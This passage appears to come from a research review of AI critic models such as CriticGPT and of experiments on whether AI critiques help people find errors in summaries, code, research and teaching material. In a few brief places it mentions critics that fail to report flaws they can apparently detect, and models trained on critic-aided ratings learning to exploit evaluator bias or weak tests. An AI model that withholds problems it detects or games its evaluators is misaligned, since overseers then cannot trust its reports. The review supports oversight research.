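| Labellers who found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The catch rate rose by 18 percentage points, but each of the two rates has a standard error of 5 points, so the true gain could be from about 4 to 32 points.

The share of valid critiques stayed steady, which is some evidence that labellers didn't accept whatever the model offered. But they also submitted more invalid critiques when they had help. Dividing the number of valid critiques by the valid share gives a total of about 0.85 critiques per summary without help and 1.35 with it, so invalid ones rose from about 0.2 to 0.4. Roughly a third of the extra critiques were invalid.

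Most of the critiques that assisted labellers submitted came from the model, and labellers edited only 15.3% of those. Yet in a separate comparison, people rated the model's critiques as substantially less helpful than human ones. A mediocre critic can still help a lot when reviewers miss most flaws. If labellers recognised every true claim in the critiques, and the model found flaws independently of them, critiques that covered the planted flaw only a quarter of the time would raise the share of flaws caught from 27% to 45%.

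Labellers who had the critiques took slightly longer than those who didn't, because they had more to write down. In the random-search model, a critique lets a reviewer stop sooner, but these labellers were told to be exhaustive. The task also took ten minutes at most, so there was little time to save.

Across all the summaries, complaints about missing information increased the most. An omission is hard to notice because it leaves no wrong sentence in the summary, but once a critique identifies the missing fact, the reader only has to check that it is in the passage and that it matters. Most of the extra critiques concerned minor faults, but labellers also found more major and critical ones.

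The results are harder to interpret for the model-written summaries, which had no planted flaw. Labellers criticised 54% of these summaries without AI critiques and 78% with them, and the average rating they gave fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. They may have detected more real faults or become more willing to object. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that some of the extra complaints were nitpicks and that labellers may have trusted the model too much.

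The critic also failed to mention some flaws that it could apparently detect. Its yes-or-no judgements of whether a summary had a flaw worked better for choosing the better of two summaries than its written critiques did, and larger models did not close this gap. A critique that doesn't mention a problem is therefore weak evidence that the problem isn't there.

### Training CriticGPT

The 2022 critic imitated human labellers, so it was unlikely to write a critique that none of them would have written. For CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which requires a score for every critique. People find it hard to score critiques of ordinary code because they may respond to style, struggle to verify obscure claims, and miss what a critique leaves out. Planting a bug in the code first gives them something definite to look for in each critique.

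A contractor inserted a subtle bug into Python code that ChatGPT had written. In one example, a function that should have returned several separate empty lists returned the same list several times, so a change to one would appear in all of them. The contractor described the bug as if reporting it in a code review, then ran an existing AI critic on the code three times. If the critic found the bug every time, the contractor was supposed to insert a subtler one. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

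The same contractor then compared four critiques of the faulty code, three from AI models and one based on the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it named the planted bug, whether it missed any severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick or a hallucinated bug, how concise it was and how good it was overall. Contractors tended to overrate their own critiques.

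The researchers then used RLHF to train a model from the GPT-4 family to write critiques, with a reward model that predicted the contractors' overall rankings.

Planting the bugs seems to have been important. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, although GPT-4 scored that comparison. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the reward model was worse because raters disagreed more when they had no known bug to refer to.

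### Contractors against the critics

To compare people with the critics, the researchers had contractors review code and write their own critiques. These contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and typically took about 50 minutes per critique. They could run the code and consult reference manuals, and they declined 4% of tasks. Other contractors rated the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

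CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. The planting procedure probably worked against the models, since contractors were supposed to replace any bug that a critic found every time. Training on planted bugs gave CriticGPT an advantage, but ChatGPT outperformed the contractors without such training.

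McAleese and colleagues attribute most of the difference to three causes, in order of importance. Contractors wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments. They sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library. Some bugs were also very hard to spot.

The contractors probably did not miss bugs for lack of time to read the code. Answers in the two parts of the training data averaged 313 and 396 tokens, perhaps 30 to 40 lines. If a contractor searched 40 lines for 50 minutes at only 100 lines an hour, the pace of the students in Dunsmore's inspection experiment, the random-search formula would predict a catch rate of 88%. Some of the 50 minutes went on writing and running code, but the contractors probably looked at many of the faulty lines and did not see what was wrong, so more time alone might not have helped them much.

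### Contractors with the critic's help

In the assisted condition, contractors started with an answer form that contained CriticGPT's critique. They could keep, edit or delete each comment and add new ones. The next comparison uses natural bugs, which are bugs that earlier raters had noticed in ChatGPT's code.

| Author of the critique | Comprehensiveness | Nitpicks and hallucinated bugs | How often raters preferred it to an unaided contractor's |
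|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest | – |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most | 62.8% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT | In between | 60.4% |

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the company's announcement of the work, reports that people with CriticGPT's help outperform those without it 60% of the time. That figure is the share of comparisons in which another contractor preferred the assisted critique, not the share of errors caught, and two equally good sets of critiques would score 50%. There is also no sign that raters preferred critiques by people working with CriticGPT to CriticGPT's own, since the two preference rates are within each other's margins of error.

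The contractors seem to have mainly filtered the model's comments. They often left comments unchanged and often deleted them, but less often added their own. Deleting comments can make a critique more accurate but can't help it catch more errors. This fits the finding that the team made fewer false claims than CriticGPT but was no more comprehensive.

A person and an AI critic working together could in principle catch more bugs than either would alone. If the critic catches 80% of bugs, the person catches 30%, and they miss bugs independently, together they will catch 86%. The teams may have shown no such gain because CriticGPT had already listed the bugs the contractors found, or because the contractors searched less once they had a list. McAleese and colleagues' comparison does not distinguish between these explanations.

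Newer data suggest that the bugs caught by people and by AI reviewers overlap, but only partly. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on real bugs from GitHub projects, half of which human reviewers had caught before the code was accepted. The best AI model, Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, counting only its top five findings for each change. Together, people and the model caught 82.1% of all the bugs. If the model had caught both kinds at its average rate, the total would have been about 86%, so the overlap lowered it by only about 4 points.

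But nobody in that study reviewed code with AI help. The 82.1% figure holds only if a team keeps every real bug that either member finds, and it doesn't account for time spent on false claims. The human catch rate of 50% also results from how the researchers assembled the bugs, so it doesn't show what share of bugs people normally catch.

### Longer critiques catch more and invent more

In one of CriticGPT's published samples, ChatGPT had written a function that was meant to open files only from a certain folder. The function checked whether a file's location began with the folder's name, so a file in another folder whose name started the same way could get through. CriticGPT caught this security flaw. It also flagged the function for opening files only for reading, although nobody had asked for more. McAleese and colleagues say it overstated the severity of its other complaints.

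Throughout the project, OpenAI's team found that critiques with more claims were more likely to include the planted bug, but also more likely to contain nitpicks and hallucinated bugs. A developer therefore has to choose how many claims a critic should make.

CriticGPT's search method turns that choice into a number. Each comment in a critique follows a "highlight", a passage quoted from the code. The method forces the model to start a highlight and generates four versions of what follows. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, makes the model start another highlight in each, and generates four continuations of both. After two more rounds like this, it has 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidate critiques. It then picks the one with the highest value of

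reward score + length modifier × number of highlights.

In an invented example, one candidate critique has two highlights and a reward score of 1.0, while another has five highlights and a score of 0.4. With a length modifier of 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the method picks the shorter critique. With a modifier of 0.3, the totals are 1.6 and 1.9, so it picks the longer one. A developer can change the modifier without retraining the model.

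McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four or five highlights, and used the four-highlight setting for most of their tests. They then plotted how comprehensive the critiques were against how often they contained false or trivial claims. Longer critiques were more comprehensive but contained such claims more often.

In signal detection terms, changing the modifier is like changing a reviewer's threshold for objecting. It moves the critic along the trade-off between comprehensiveness and false claims without making it better at telling real bugs from imaginary ones. A better critic makes fewer false claims at the same level of comprehensiveness. CriticGPT without the search was more cautious than ChatGPT and sometimes less comprehensive, partly because it had received less training. It caught more natural bugs and was more precise than a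 version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

The teams of contractors and CriticGPT did better than any point on the model's own curve. Contractors' deletions therefore improved the critiques in a way that shorter critiques from the model did not. This is the paper's best evidence that people added something, but it comes from raters' judgements of comprehensiveness on natural bugs, so it doesn't measure how many unknown errors the teams caught.

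Newer systems show the same trade-off. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compared several AI agents that review code changes. Claude Code caught 23–29% of the known issues with two of the models it ran on, but only 7–8% of its comments matched a known issue (its precision). Codex caught 5%, with a precision of 28%. The paper's own system caught 12–20%, with a precision of 25–38%. The researchers credit that precision to a separate step in which the system reviews its own comments. As with *CR-Bench*, comments about real but unlisted problems lower these precision figures.

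In *SWE-PRBench* (2026), likewise, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek V3 detected more issues than Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o but also hallucinated more. Hallucination rates across the models tested ranged from 0.19 to 0.42. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) treats the drawback of a "louder critic" as already established by the CriticGPT work, and gives a false-alarm rate beside every catch rate.

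### Choosing between two programs

McAleese and colleagues directly tested whether AI critiques help people judge which code is correct, which a better list of bugs doesn't guarantee. For each difficult programming-competition problem, they gave contractors two solutions, one that passed all its tests and one that failed, with an AI critique of each. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run the code. The critiques did not significantly improve their choices.

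The researchers suspect that the critic was too weak. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve problems this hard, but each solution received only one critique, written by an early model without the search method. The critic often couldn't spot the bug either, so a contractor with critiques of both solutions may have had two lists of complaints and no good way to tell which one mattered.

Saunders and colleagues had also begun by asking people to compare answers, but found this task harder to work with and switched to asking them to list faults. Similarly, in the debate experiments with *QuALITY* passages, showing readers arguments for both options did not make their choices more accurate. OpenAI's positive results are thus mainly about finding and describing faults, and the evidence that critiques helped people choose the right answer is much weaker.

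The 20-minute limit alone doesn't explain the failure, because every contractor had the same limit and none could run the code. A current model would probably write far more useful critiques of these programs than a GPT-4-sized critic did. McAleese and colleagues expected this kind of test to become more informative as critics improved.

### A second look at "flawless" answers

CriticGPT was trained on code, but the researchers also tried it on ChatGPT's general training data, most of which was not code. They used the version without the search to critique each answer in a large set that one rater had called "flawless". Whenever a critique listed a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor indicated that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a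 second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had claimed a problem, while the 6% appears to cover "flawless" answers in general, so the fourfold difference doesn't mean that critiques made contractors four times as good at finding errors. If the critic had flagged a quarter of the answers, 24% of that quarter would be 6% of the total, the same rate as in the check without critiques. Even then the critic would have been useful, because contractors would have found as many poor answers by reviewing a quarter of the answers as by reviewing all of them without critiques.

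Part of the difference could also come from contractors believing false critiques. Nobody independently established which of the marked-down answers were faulty. For example, if 10 of 100 flagged answers had a serious fault, and contractors accepted all 10 true critiques and 14 of the 90 false ones, they would mark down 24 answers, more than half of them wrongly.

AI help can mislead people. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked facts with help from an AI system. When the system was wrong, raters who saw its verdict, or its evidence and reasoning, did worse than raters without help. Showing raters a debate or plain search results did no harm in those cases, but it also didn't help when the system was right. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the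 AI. OpenAI acknowledges that its trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing hallucinated problems.

The contractors left the rating substantially unchanged in the other 76% of cases, so they did not defer completely. They also regularly deleted CriticGPT's comments in the code experiment. CriticGPT found planted bugs in code, so it probably found some real faults here as well, but how much of the 24% those faults account for is unknown.

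A better test would randomly assign the answers that the critic had flagged to reviewers with and without the critique, which would remove the selection problem. Experts who had not seen the critique would also need to decide, without a time limit, which answers were faulty. Their judgments would help show whether the critique led reviewers to real errors or only persuaded them to mark answers down. Answers wrongly marked down would then count against the critic as false alarms.

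McAleese and colleagues also found that when they prioritized rechecking answers whose critiques had high reward scores, contractors were more likely to find a problem and the critiques contained fewer hallucinations.

### What later work has addressed

CriticGPT reviewed short, self-contained pieces of code and could not look at other files. The researchers did not study bugs spread over many lines, which people with less working memory seem to find especially hard. In 2025, Trębacz and colleagues wrote that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice" and described a reviewer that can search a whole project and run code. With these abilities, a GPT-5 model caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms.

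However, *SWE-PRBench* found that adding the contents of files to the code change made every model it tested perform worse. OpenAI's reviewer may benefit from more context because it can look up what it needs and test for suspected problems, whereas a model that is simply given more text may be distracted by it.

Planted bugs also differ from the mistakes models make on their own, and McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to plant more realistic ones. Trębacz and colleagues instead evaluated their reviewer on recent changes to open-source projects and on known issues in OpenAI's own code. The reviewer found a larger share of the known issues in human-written code than in AI-written code. That gap matters if AI writes most of the code under review, though the issues in the two kinds of code may not have been equally hard to find.

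The best balance between catches and false claims for RLHF raters is still unknown. Trębacz and colleagues favoured precision for working programmers, but programmers' preference for fewer comments doesn't show what would produce the best training data. The researchers can adjust the balance with written instructions, which range from reporting only the most critical problems to sharing as many findings as possible. A newer model, GPT-5.1-Codex, had a higher catch rate and higher precision than GPT-5, so developers can sometimes reduce false alarms without catching fewer errors.

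To settle that, researchers would have to collect ratings with critics at several settings, train a model on each set of ratings and compare the results. McAleese and colleagues considered this too expensive. They assumed that if raters catch more bugs, the model trained on their ratings will be better, but they note that this could fail if a critic removes some human errors while introducing a consistent bias of its own. The model could then learn to exploit that bias, much as Wen's models learned to exploit evaluators' weak tests.

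The count of hallucinated bugs also depends on human judgments, which can be wrong. Trębacz, who also designed CriticGPT's search method, said in a talk about her work with colleagues that very experienced engineers struggled to judge whether a comment on someone else's code was correct. Several times she thought an AI comment on her own code was wrong, then found after an hour of investigation that it was right. In the earlier invented example, a critique saved 21 minutes on 300 lines, so a single false comment that took an hour to refute would more than cancel the saving.

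## Experiments that give practising experts AI help

OpenAI tested its critic models on contractors. Other researchers have tested AI help, mostly from general-purpose 2024 models, on professional developers, social scientists and teachers, with less encouraging results. In one experiment, developers caught as many planted issues with help as without it. In another, researchers with an AI assistant reported fewer serious errors than those who worked alone.

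### Developers who start from a ChatGPT review

Tufano and colleagues compared three ways of reviewing the same small programs. Some developers worked alone. Others started with a GPT-4 review, which the researchers got by giving ChatGPT a one-line request for a detailed code review. The third group started with a review that named every planted issue. The researchers wrote this review themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told participants that it was generated automatically. It stands in for a future AI critic that finds every planted issue and reports no false ones.

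Each developer was supposed to do three reviews, one of each kind, each on a different program of 75 to 528 lines. The comments from the supplied review were already in the code editor, where developers could keep, change or delete them and add their own. Not everyone finished all three reviews, so the researchers selected 24 reviews per condition that covered the same programs equally often.

| | Alone | With ChatGPT's review | With the complete review |
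|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Issues reported per review, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Distinct lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time per review, average (median) | 42 (37) minutes | 56 (42) minutes | 57 (50) minutes |
| Reviewers' confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, so developers who started from them found only slightly more of these issues than ChatGPT did, and about as many as colleagues who had no help. They kept an average of 89% of the issues that ChatGPT raised, which made their reviews longer, but the additional issues were mostly minor. On the severity scale from 1 to 3, the unplanted issues that ChatGPT raised averaged 1.6, slightly below those that people found alone. In one low-rated comment, ChatGPT called the logic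 of a method sound and suggested explaining its conditions, although the code was fairly clear. ChatGPT missed the hexadecimal conversion that used base 8.

Participants in an experiment have little reason to delete a harmless comment, because nobody has to act on it afterwards, so a high share of kept comments doesn't show that the comments were worth making. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT reviewed 179 real code changes, and only about 40% of the issues it raised that human reviewers hadn't were meaningful. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites earlier work in which 60–70% of language models' comments in everyday projects stayed unresolved.

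Neither kind of help saved time. Assisted reviews took longer on average, though the differences were not statistically significant and the researchers discarded 13 of the 72 timings as measurement errors. Developers given the complete review spent 17 minutes on average reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for those who wrote theirs from scratch. The earlier formula for when a critique is worth using assumes that it saves time by letting the reviewer stop searching sooner, but these developers did not know that their review was complete and so had no good reason to stop.

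The study found that ChatGPT's review made no difference to the catch rate, but the estimate is imprecise. The researchers' statistical model adjusts for the program, the type of issue and the developer's experience. It estimates almost exactly the same odds of catching a planted issue with and without ChatGPT's review, with a margin of error from half the odds to twice the odds. If unaided developers catch an issue half of the time, developers with ChatGPT's review might catch it anywhere from a third to two thirds of the time. The true margin is probably wider, because the model treats issues in the same review as independent. Tufano and colleagues warn that the study may have been too small.

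### Anchoring on marked lines

Tufano and colleagues think that ChatGPT's review drew developers towards the places it marked and away from the rest of the code. Psychologists call this attachment to a starting point *anchoring*. A rough calculation supports this explanation. A developer who catches 50% of issues and an AI that catches 42% should together catch 71%, if they miss issues independently and the developer keeps every true comment. The assisted developers caught 50%, so they found only about one in seven of the issues that ChatGPT had not listed (8 of the remaining 58 percentage points).

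But the same numbers could arise without any anchoring. If ChatGPT found only issues that developers would have found anyway, the total would be 50% even if they searched as hard as they would without it. Separating the two explanations would require checking how often unaided developers caught the issues that ChatGPT missed.

Part of the drop from 484 distinct lines to 371 is automatic, so it is less direct evidence than it seems. Two developers who keep the same comments will have commented on the same lines, even if both read everything else carefully. The number of lines that a single review covered did not clearly differ between conditions.

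The complete review allows a better check for anchoring, because it listed only planted issues. Developers who had it reported 9.6 issues on average, of which 4 came from the review, so they added about 5.6. Unaided developers reported 7.7 issues on average. They found about half of the planted issues, which averaged four per program, so roughly 5.7 of the issues they reported were others. On this rough count, both groups reported about the same number of issues beyond the planted ones. Anchoring may still have occurred with ChatGPT's longer and weaker reviews, but there is less evidence for it than the paper's warning to companies suggests.

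In an older experiment, *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) tested the effect of a single comment on code review. They asked 85 people, two thirds of them working programmers, to each review one of two code changes. Each change had three bugs, two of one type and one of another. About half of the participants saw a comment, apparently from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two similar bugs. The researchers had expected the comment to help people find the second bug of that type and to distract them from the other type.

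| Bug still to be found | With the comment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Change 1: second missing check for an empty ("null") input | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Change 1: bug of the other type | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Change 2: second mishandled special case | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Change 2: bug of the other type | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. Reviewers rarely check whether a method's inputs might be empty, because they assume the calling code has done so. The comment reminded them that this assumption could be wrong. Reviewers already look for mishandled special cases, so a reminder about those added little. Half of the people who caught the second special-case bug after seeing the comment still said it had influenced them extremely, so reviewers' own reports are a poor measure of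 a comment's influence.

Spadini and colleagues conclude that existing comments act as helpful reminders and do not make reviewers miss other bugs. The reminder effect is large, but the evidence about other bugs is weaker. Across both changes, 63% of people with the comment found the bug of the other type, compared with 71% of those without it. With so few people, the true effect could be anything from a loss of nearly 30 percentage points to a gain of about 10.

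The comment was also very different from the AI critiques in Tufano's experiment. It was a single true statement about a real bug, whereas ChatGPT raised almost nine issues per program, many of them trivial. A short comment on a neglected type of error may widen a reviewer's search, while a long list of ordinary complaints leaves less time to search. Neither experiment varied the number of comments, so this is only a possible explanation for their different results.

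### Social scientists with ChatGPT

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, tested AI help on natural errors in published research. They randomly assigned 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, to 103 teams of about three people. Each team received a study from a leading economics, political science or psychology journal, with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors and propose further checks on the findings. The organisers had chosen studies with errors they knew about but had not made public, such as incorrectly merged datasets or analyses that did not match their description in the article.

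Thirty-three teams worked without AI. Another 35 could use ChatGPT however they liked. The researchers in the other 35 teams had to have ChatGPT do the work and could not read the article, data or code themselves. The events took place in 2024, and the main models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

| Average per team | No AI | ChatGPT as assistant | ChatGPT in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
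| Minor errors found | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |

A major error is one that could affect the claim being tested. After adjustment for differences between events and teams, teams with ChatGPT as an assistant found about one fewer major error than teams without AI, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 1.7. The difference in minor errors could easily be due to chance. The researchers detected no rise in false reports, and assisted teams made slightly fewer of them, so they don't seem to have lost time to errors that ChatGPT invented and they believed.

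The gap looks smaller when Brodeur and colleagues count only the errors the organisers already knew about. Teams missed 85% of these overall, and assisted teams missed 4 percentage points more than unaided ones, with a margin of error from 5 points fewer to 14 points more. The adjusted figures imply catch rates of very roughly 22% without AI, 18% with ChatGPT as an assistant and 7% with ChatGPT in the lead. A few unaided teams may have pulled up their group's average number of major errors found, since the standard deviation was 2.6, larger than the average. Unaided teams that used the statistics program Stata did especially well. The experiment is good evidence that ChatGPT did not help these researchers find serious errors, and weaker evidence that it made them worse at finding them.

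A lack of time doesn't obviously explain the misses. Unaided teams that found a major error took less than two hours on average to find their first, and teams could leave before the seven hours were up. Motivation may have mattered more. Everyone became a co-author of the paper regardless of how their team did, and the researchers suggest that people without AI may have tried harder, while those with it may have left some of the responsibility to the AI. The usage data don't clearly support this. Assisted teams that sent ChatGPT more requests found more errors, but the difference was not statistically significant, and those teams may simply have been more diligent.

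Assisted teams took 93 minutes to reproduce the results and unaided teams took 82, a difference well within what chance could produce. In focus groups the following year, people from the assisted teams still said that ChatGPT had sped up their work.

These teams had a chat assistant and an hour of training in how to use it, but they did not receive a critique and had to learn how to ask the assistant about the study. Some of them used it to locate files or write routine code, which may free up time but does not point to an error. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what would have happened if each team had started with a list of suspected mistakes with line numbers.

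### When the assistant is wrong

*EduPanel* tested whether experts notice errors planted in an AI assistant's output. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 educational videos and scored each on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing, from 1 to 5. In a second round, they saw the AI's scores and reasons, recorded how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had altered 34 of the AI's 120 scores but later excluded eight alterations as invalid. The remaining 26 each differed from the AI's original score by at least two points. The researchers told the experts that the assistant could be wrong and that they should verify its output, but did not mention the alterations.

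The experts objected to 44% of these 26 scores, and did so more often when the altered score was too generous (51%) than when it was too harsh (40%). They also objected more often to bigger errors, rising from 29% of two-point alterations to 41% of three-point and 55% of four-point ones. Four points is the largest error possible on a five-point scale, yet the experts let nearly half of these pass without clear disagreement. They rarely changed their own ratings, which limited both the harm from faulty scores and the benefit from accurate ones.

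The assistant did find things the experts had missed. One video on cell division placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. All 12 experts accepted the explanation, and one of them said they lacked the knowledge to judge it, but the assistant identified the mistake. The researchers count at most 16 cases in which the assistant was right about something the experts as a group had overlooked.

On unaltered scores, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's assessment. This improvement is partly due to the study's method, because the researcher who set the reference scores had read the AI's comments first. Measured against the experts' initial consensus, the improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points. The experts also agreed with one another more in the second round. The paper treats this as independent evidence of a benefit, but twelve people who have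 just seen the same score will tend to agree more whether or not the score is right.

### A first pass before the critique

The experts in *EduPanel* committed to a judgement before they saw the AI's. Tufano and colleagues recommend the same order for code review, with the automated review as an extra check after the manual one, but they did not test this order.

A critique that arrives after the reviewer has finished searching cannot influence that search. A reviewer who has written down 50% of the issues will not end up with fewer unless they delete some. With ChatGPT's reviews from Tufano's experiment, the total would rise to 71% if ChatGPT and the reviewer missed issues independently and the reviewer kept every true comment. It would stay at 50% if ChatGPT found only issues the reviewer had already found. This order takes more time, since the reviewer does the whole search alone and then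 has to check the comments. People may also defend their first verdict. The low rate of revision in *EduPanel* is consistent with that, but no group saw the AI's scores first, so it is unclear whether the order was responsible.

A fair test of this order needs another group that takes a second look without AI, because people notice things on a second reading anyway. In the earlier random-search example, a second half hour on 300 lines raised the catch rate by 23 percentage points without any help. *EduPanel* had no such group, so part of its small improvement may have come from practice or from thinking again.

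A reviewer can also decide when to ask for help. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a field experiment in which developers used an AI assistant in two ways. When the assistant responded only when consulted, developers kept to their usual routine and examined all of the code without unconsciously relying on the AI's first hints. However, the experiment studied developers' experience of the tool, so it doesn't show whether reviewers who feel independent catch more bugs.

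### How much to show, and how

Newer trials have varied what reviewers see on the screen. They mostly measure trust, agreement or speed, which are easier to record than how many errors reviewers catch.

Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, showed 34 people real changes to a Python project, each with an AI recommendation to accept or reject it. The recommendations came with no reasons, with a list of review comments, or with the comments plus short explanations next to the relevant code. People trusted the version with explanations most, rating it 3.99 out of 5, but they followed the recommendation most often, 89% of the time, when they saw only the comments. The amount of explanation didn't significantly change how long they took. Gao and colleagues suggest that detailed explanations may give people more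 to question. That would be useful if people mainly questioned the wrong recommendations, but the agreement rate doesn't show whether they did.

Accurate help doesn't reliably save time in other kinds of expert work either. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, had 24 professional translators correct machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Some worked on plain text, while others saw possible errors highlighted. Either an AI system had picked these out, or at least two of three earlier translators had corrected them. Highlights based on earlier translators' corrections are close to the best that any tool could offer, much like Tufano's complete review. Yet no kind of highlight made translators consistently faster, and they spent longer on passages where more of the text was highlighted. Two thirds of the translators who had highlights were slower with them than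 without them on medical abstracts, but two thirds were faster with them on social media posts.

### Why OpenAI's critics helped more

Saunders and colleagues found that AI critiques raised the share of planted flaws people caught in summaries from 27% to 45%, and contractors using CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone. Tufano found no effect, but some of this contrast could be chance. The increase from 27% to 45% slightly more than doubles the odds of catching a flaw, which is only just outside Tufano's margin of error, and that margin understates the uncertainty.

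The experiments also differ in ways that would lead one to expect different results.

| Experiment | Critic compared with unaided reviewers | How the help arrived | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues, summaries | Critiques less helpful than human ones, but reviewers missed most flaws | Up to eight critiques, best first | Planted flaw found |
| McAleese and colleagues, code | Caught many more bugs | Comments already in the answer form | Raters' judgements of the critique |
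| Tufano and colleagues, code | Caught slightly fewer issues | Comments already in the editor | Planted issues found |
| Brodeur and colleagues, published studies | Far weaker when it worked almost alone | Chat, on request | Errors found |

The quality of the critic relative to the reviewer probably matters most. Suppose a reviewer keeps a share *a* of all errors from the critique and then finds a share *s* of those that remain. The assisted catch rate is

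*a* + (1 − *a*)*s*.

If Tufano's developers kept all of ChatGPT's true findings, *a* was 42% and *s* about 14%, which gives 50%. If they had searched just as little beyond the critique but used a critic that caught 80%, they would have caught 83%. Reviewers who rely on a critic in the same way will therefore do badly when it is worse than they are and well when it is better. CriticGPT was much better at finding bugs than the contractors who used it, so they could improve their reviews by doing little more than deleting its worst comments.

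The formula also suggests that Tufano's and Brodeur's results are a poor guide to what a stronger critic would do. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* describes newer AI reviewers that can inspect the rest of a project and use development tools, whereas Tufano's ChatGPT had only the program in its prompt. Tufano's developers usually kept everything in the complete review, so they would probably have accepted a strong critic's true findings too. But the complete review contained no false claims, so we can't tell from it how well developers would reject the issues invented by a critic that also catches 80% of the real ones.

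Training alone is a less convincing explanation. OpenAI trained CriticGPT for the task, whereas Tufano's ChatGPT had one line of instructions and could fill its review with polite generalities. But in OpenAI's experiment, ordinary ChatGPT also caught many more planted bugs than the contractors did, so the reviewers and the code must account for some of the difference. OpenAI's contractors wrote short reviews and sometimes did not know the libraries the code used. Tufano and colleagues deliberately chose programs that any experienced developer could follow, which left less for an AI to add. About seven in ten of their planted issues concerned how easy the code was to maintain, such as duplicated code or inaccurate documentation, and a critic built to find bugs might not have mentioned those either.

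Tufano's developers and OpenAI's contractors both started with comments already in place, so the way the help arrived can't explain why the developers gained less. It may explain much of Brodeur's result, because researchers in that experiment had to think of the right question before ChatGPT could point to anything.

The same set of reviews could lead to opposite conclusions about AI help, depending on the measure. OpenAI's raters preferred critiques that contractors had written with CriticGPT's help to unaided ones about 60% of the time. Tufano's developers wrote an average of 28 sentences with ChatGPT's review and 16 without it, and reported 50% more issues with it. Raters comparing those reviews might well have preferred the assisted ones as more thorough, although both sets contained the same share of the planted issues. Saunders and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment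 on summaries by counting planted flaws, and their result is the best evidence that critiques can raise the share of flaws people catch.

A stronger critic also makes claims that are harder for an expert to check. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One scientist wrote that Gemini 3.0 had found a problem in raw code that a human reviewer would not have opened. If the AI had understood the code correctly, the scientist added, the paper's core data were basically wrong. Another, who had not read all of the code, thought the AI seemed right that a check was missing but could not rule out that it was somewhere else. A third relied on Claude Code, another AI system, to decide whether the criticism was valid.

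## Workplace records and surveys of review

Companies and conferences record how long reviews take, how many problems people report and what happens to the work afterwards. These records cover far more reviews than any experiment and come from people with real deadlines. But nobody plants errors in ordinary work or keeps a list of what reviewers should have found, so the records can't include the errors that everyone missed.

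### Review speed and change size

*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) has more complete data than most studies on the defects that reviewers missed. It uses two data sets, covering 371 and 246 programs, from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which programmers review their own work and log every defect they find, including those that reviews missed and testing later caught. Slower reviews removed a larger share of the defects, even after adjustment for the programmers' ability. At the recommended pace of 200 lines an hour or less, programmers found nearly two-thirds of the defects in design reviews and more than half in code reviews.

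*Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), which also uses records from these courses, reports that design reviews caught 53% of design defects. All these figures somewhat overstate the catch rate, because the totals leave out defects that both review and testing missed. They also come from people checking programs they had just written rather than a colleague's code.

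The common advice to review no more than 200 to 400 lines of code at a time comes from a 2006 study of about 2,500 code reviews at Cisco. Its author, Jason Cohen, had founded Smart Bear, which sold the review software Cisco's programmers were using, so he had a commercial interest in frequent, small reviews. Reviewers reported fewer defects per thousand lines when they reviewed larger changes or read faster. But Cohen did not know how many defects the code contained, so he could not calculate what share the reviewers caught.

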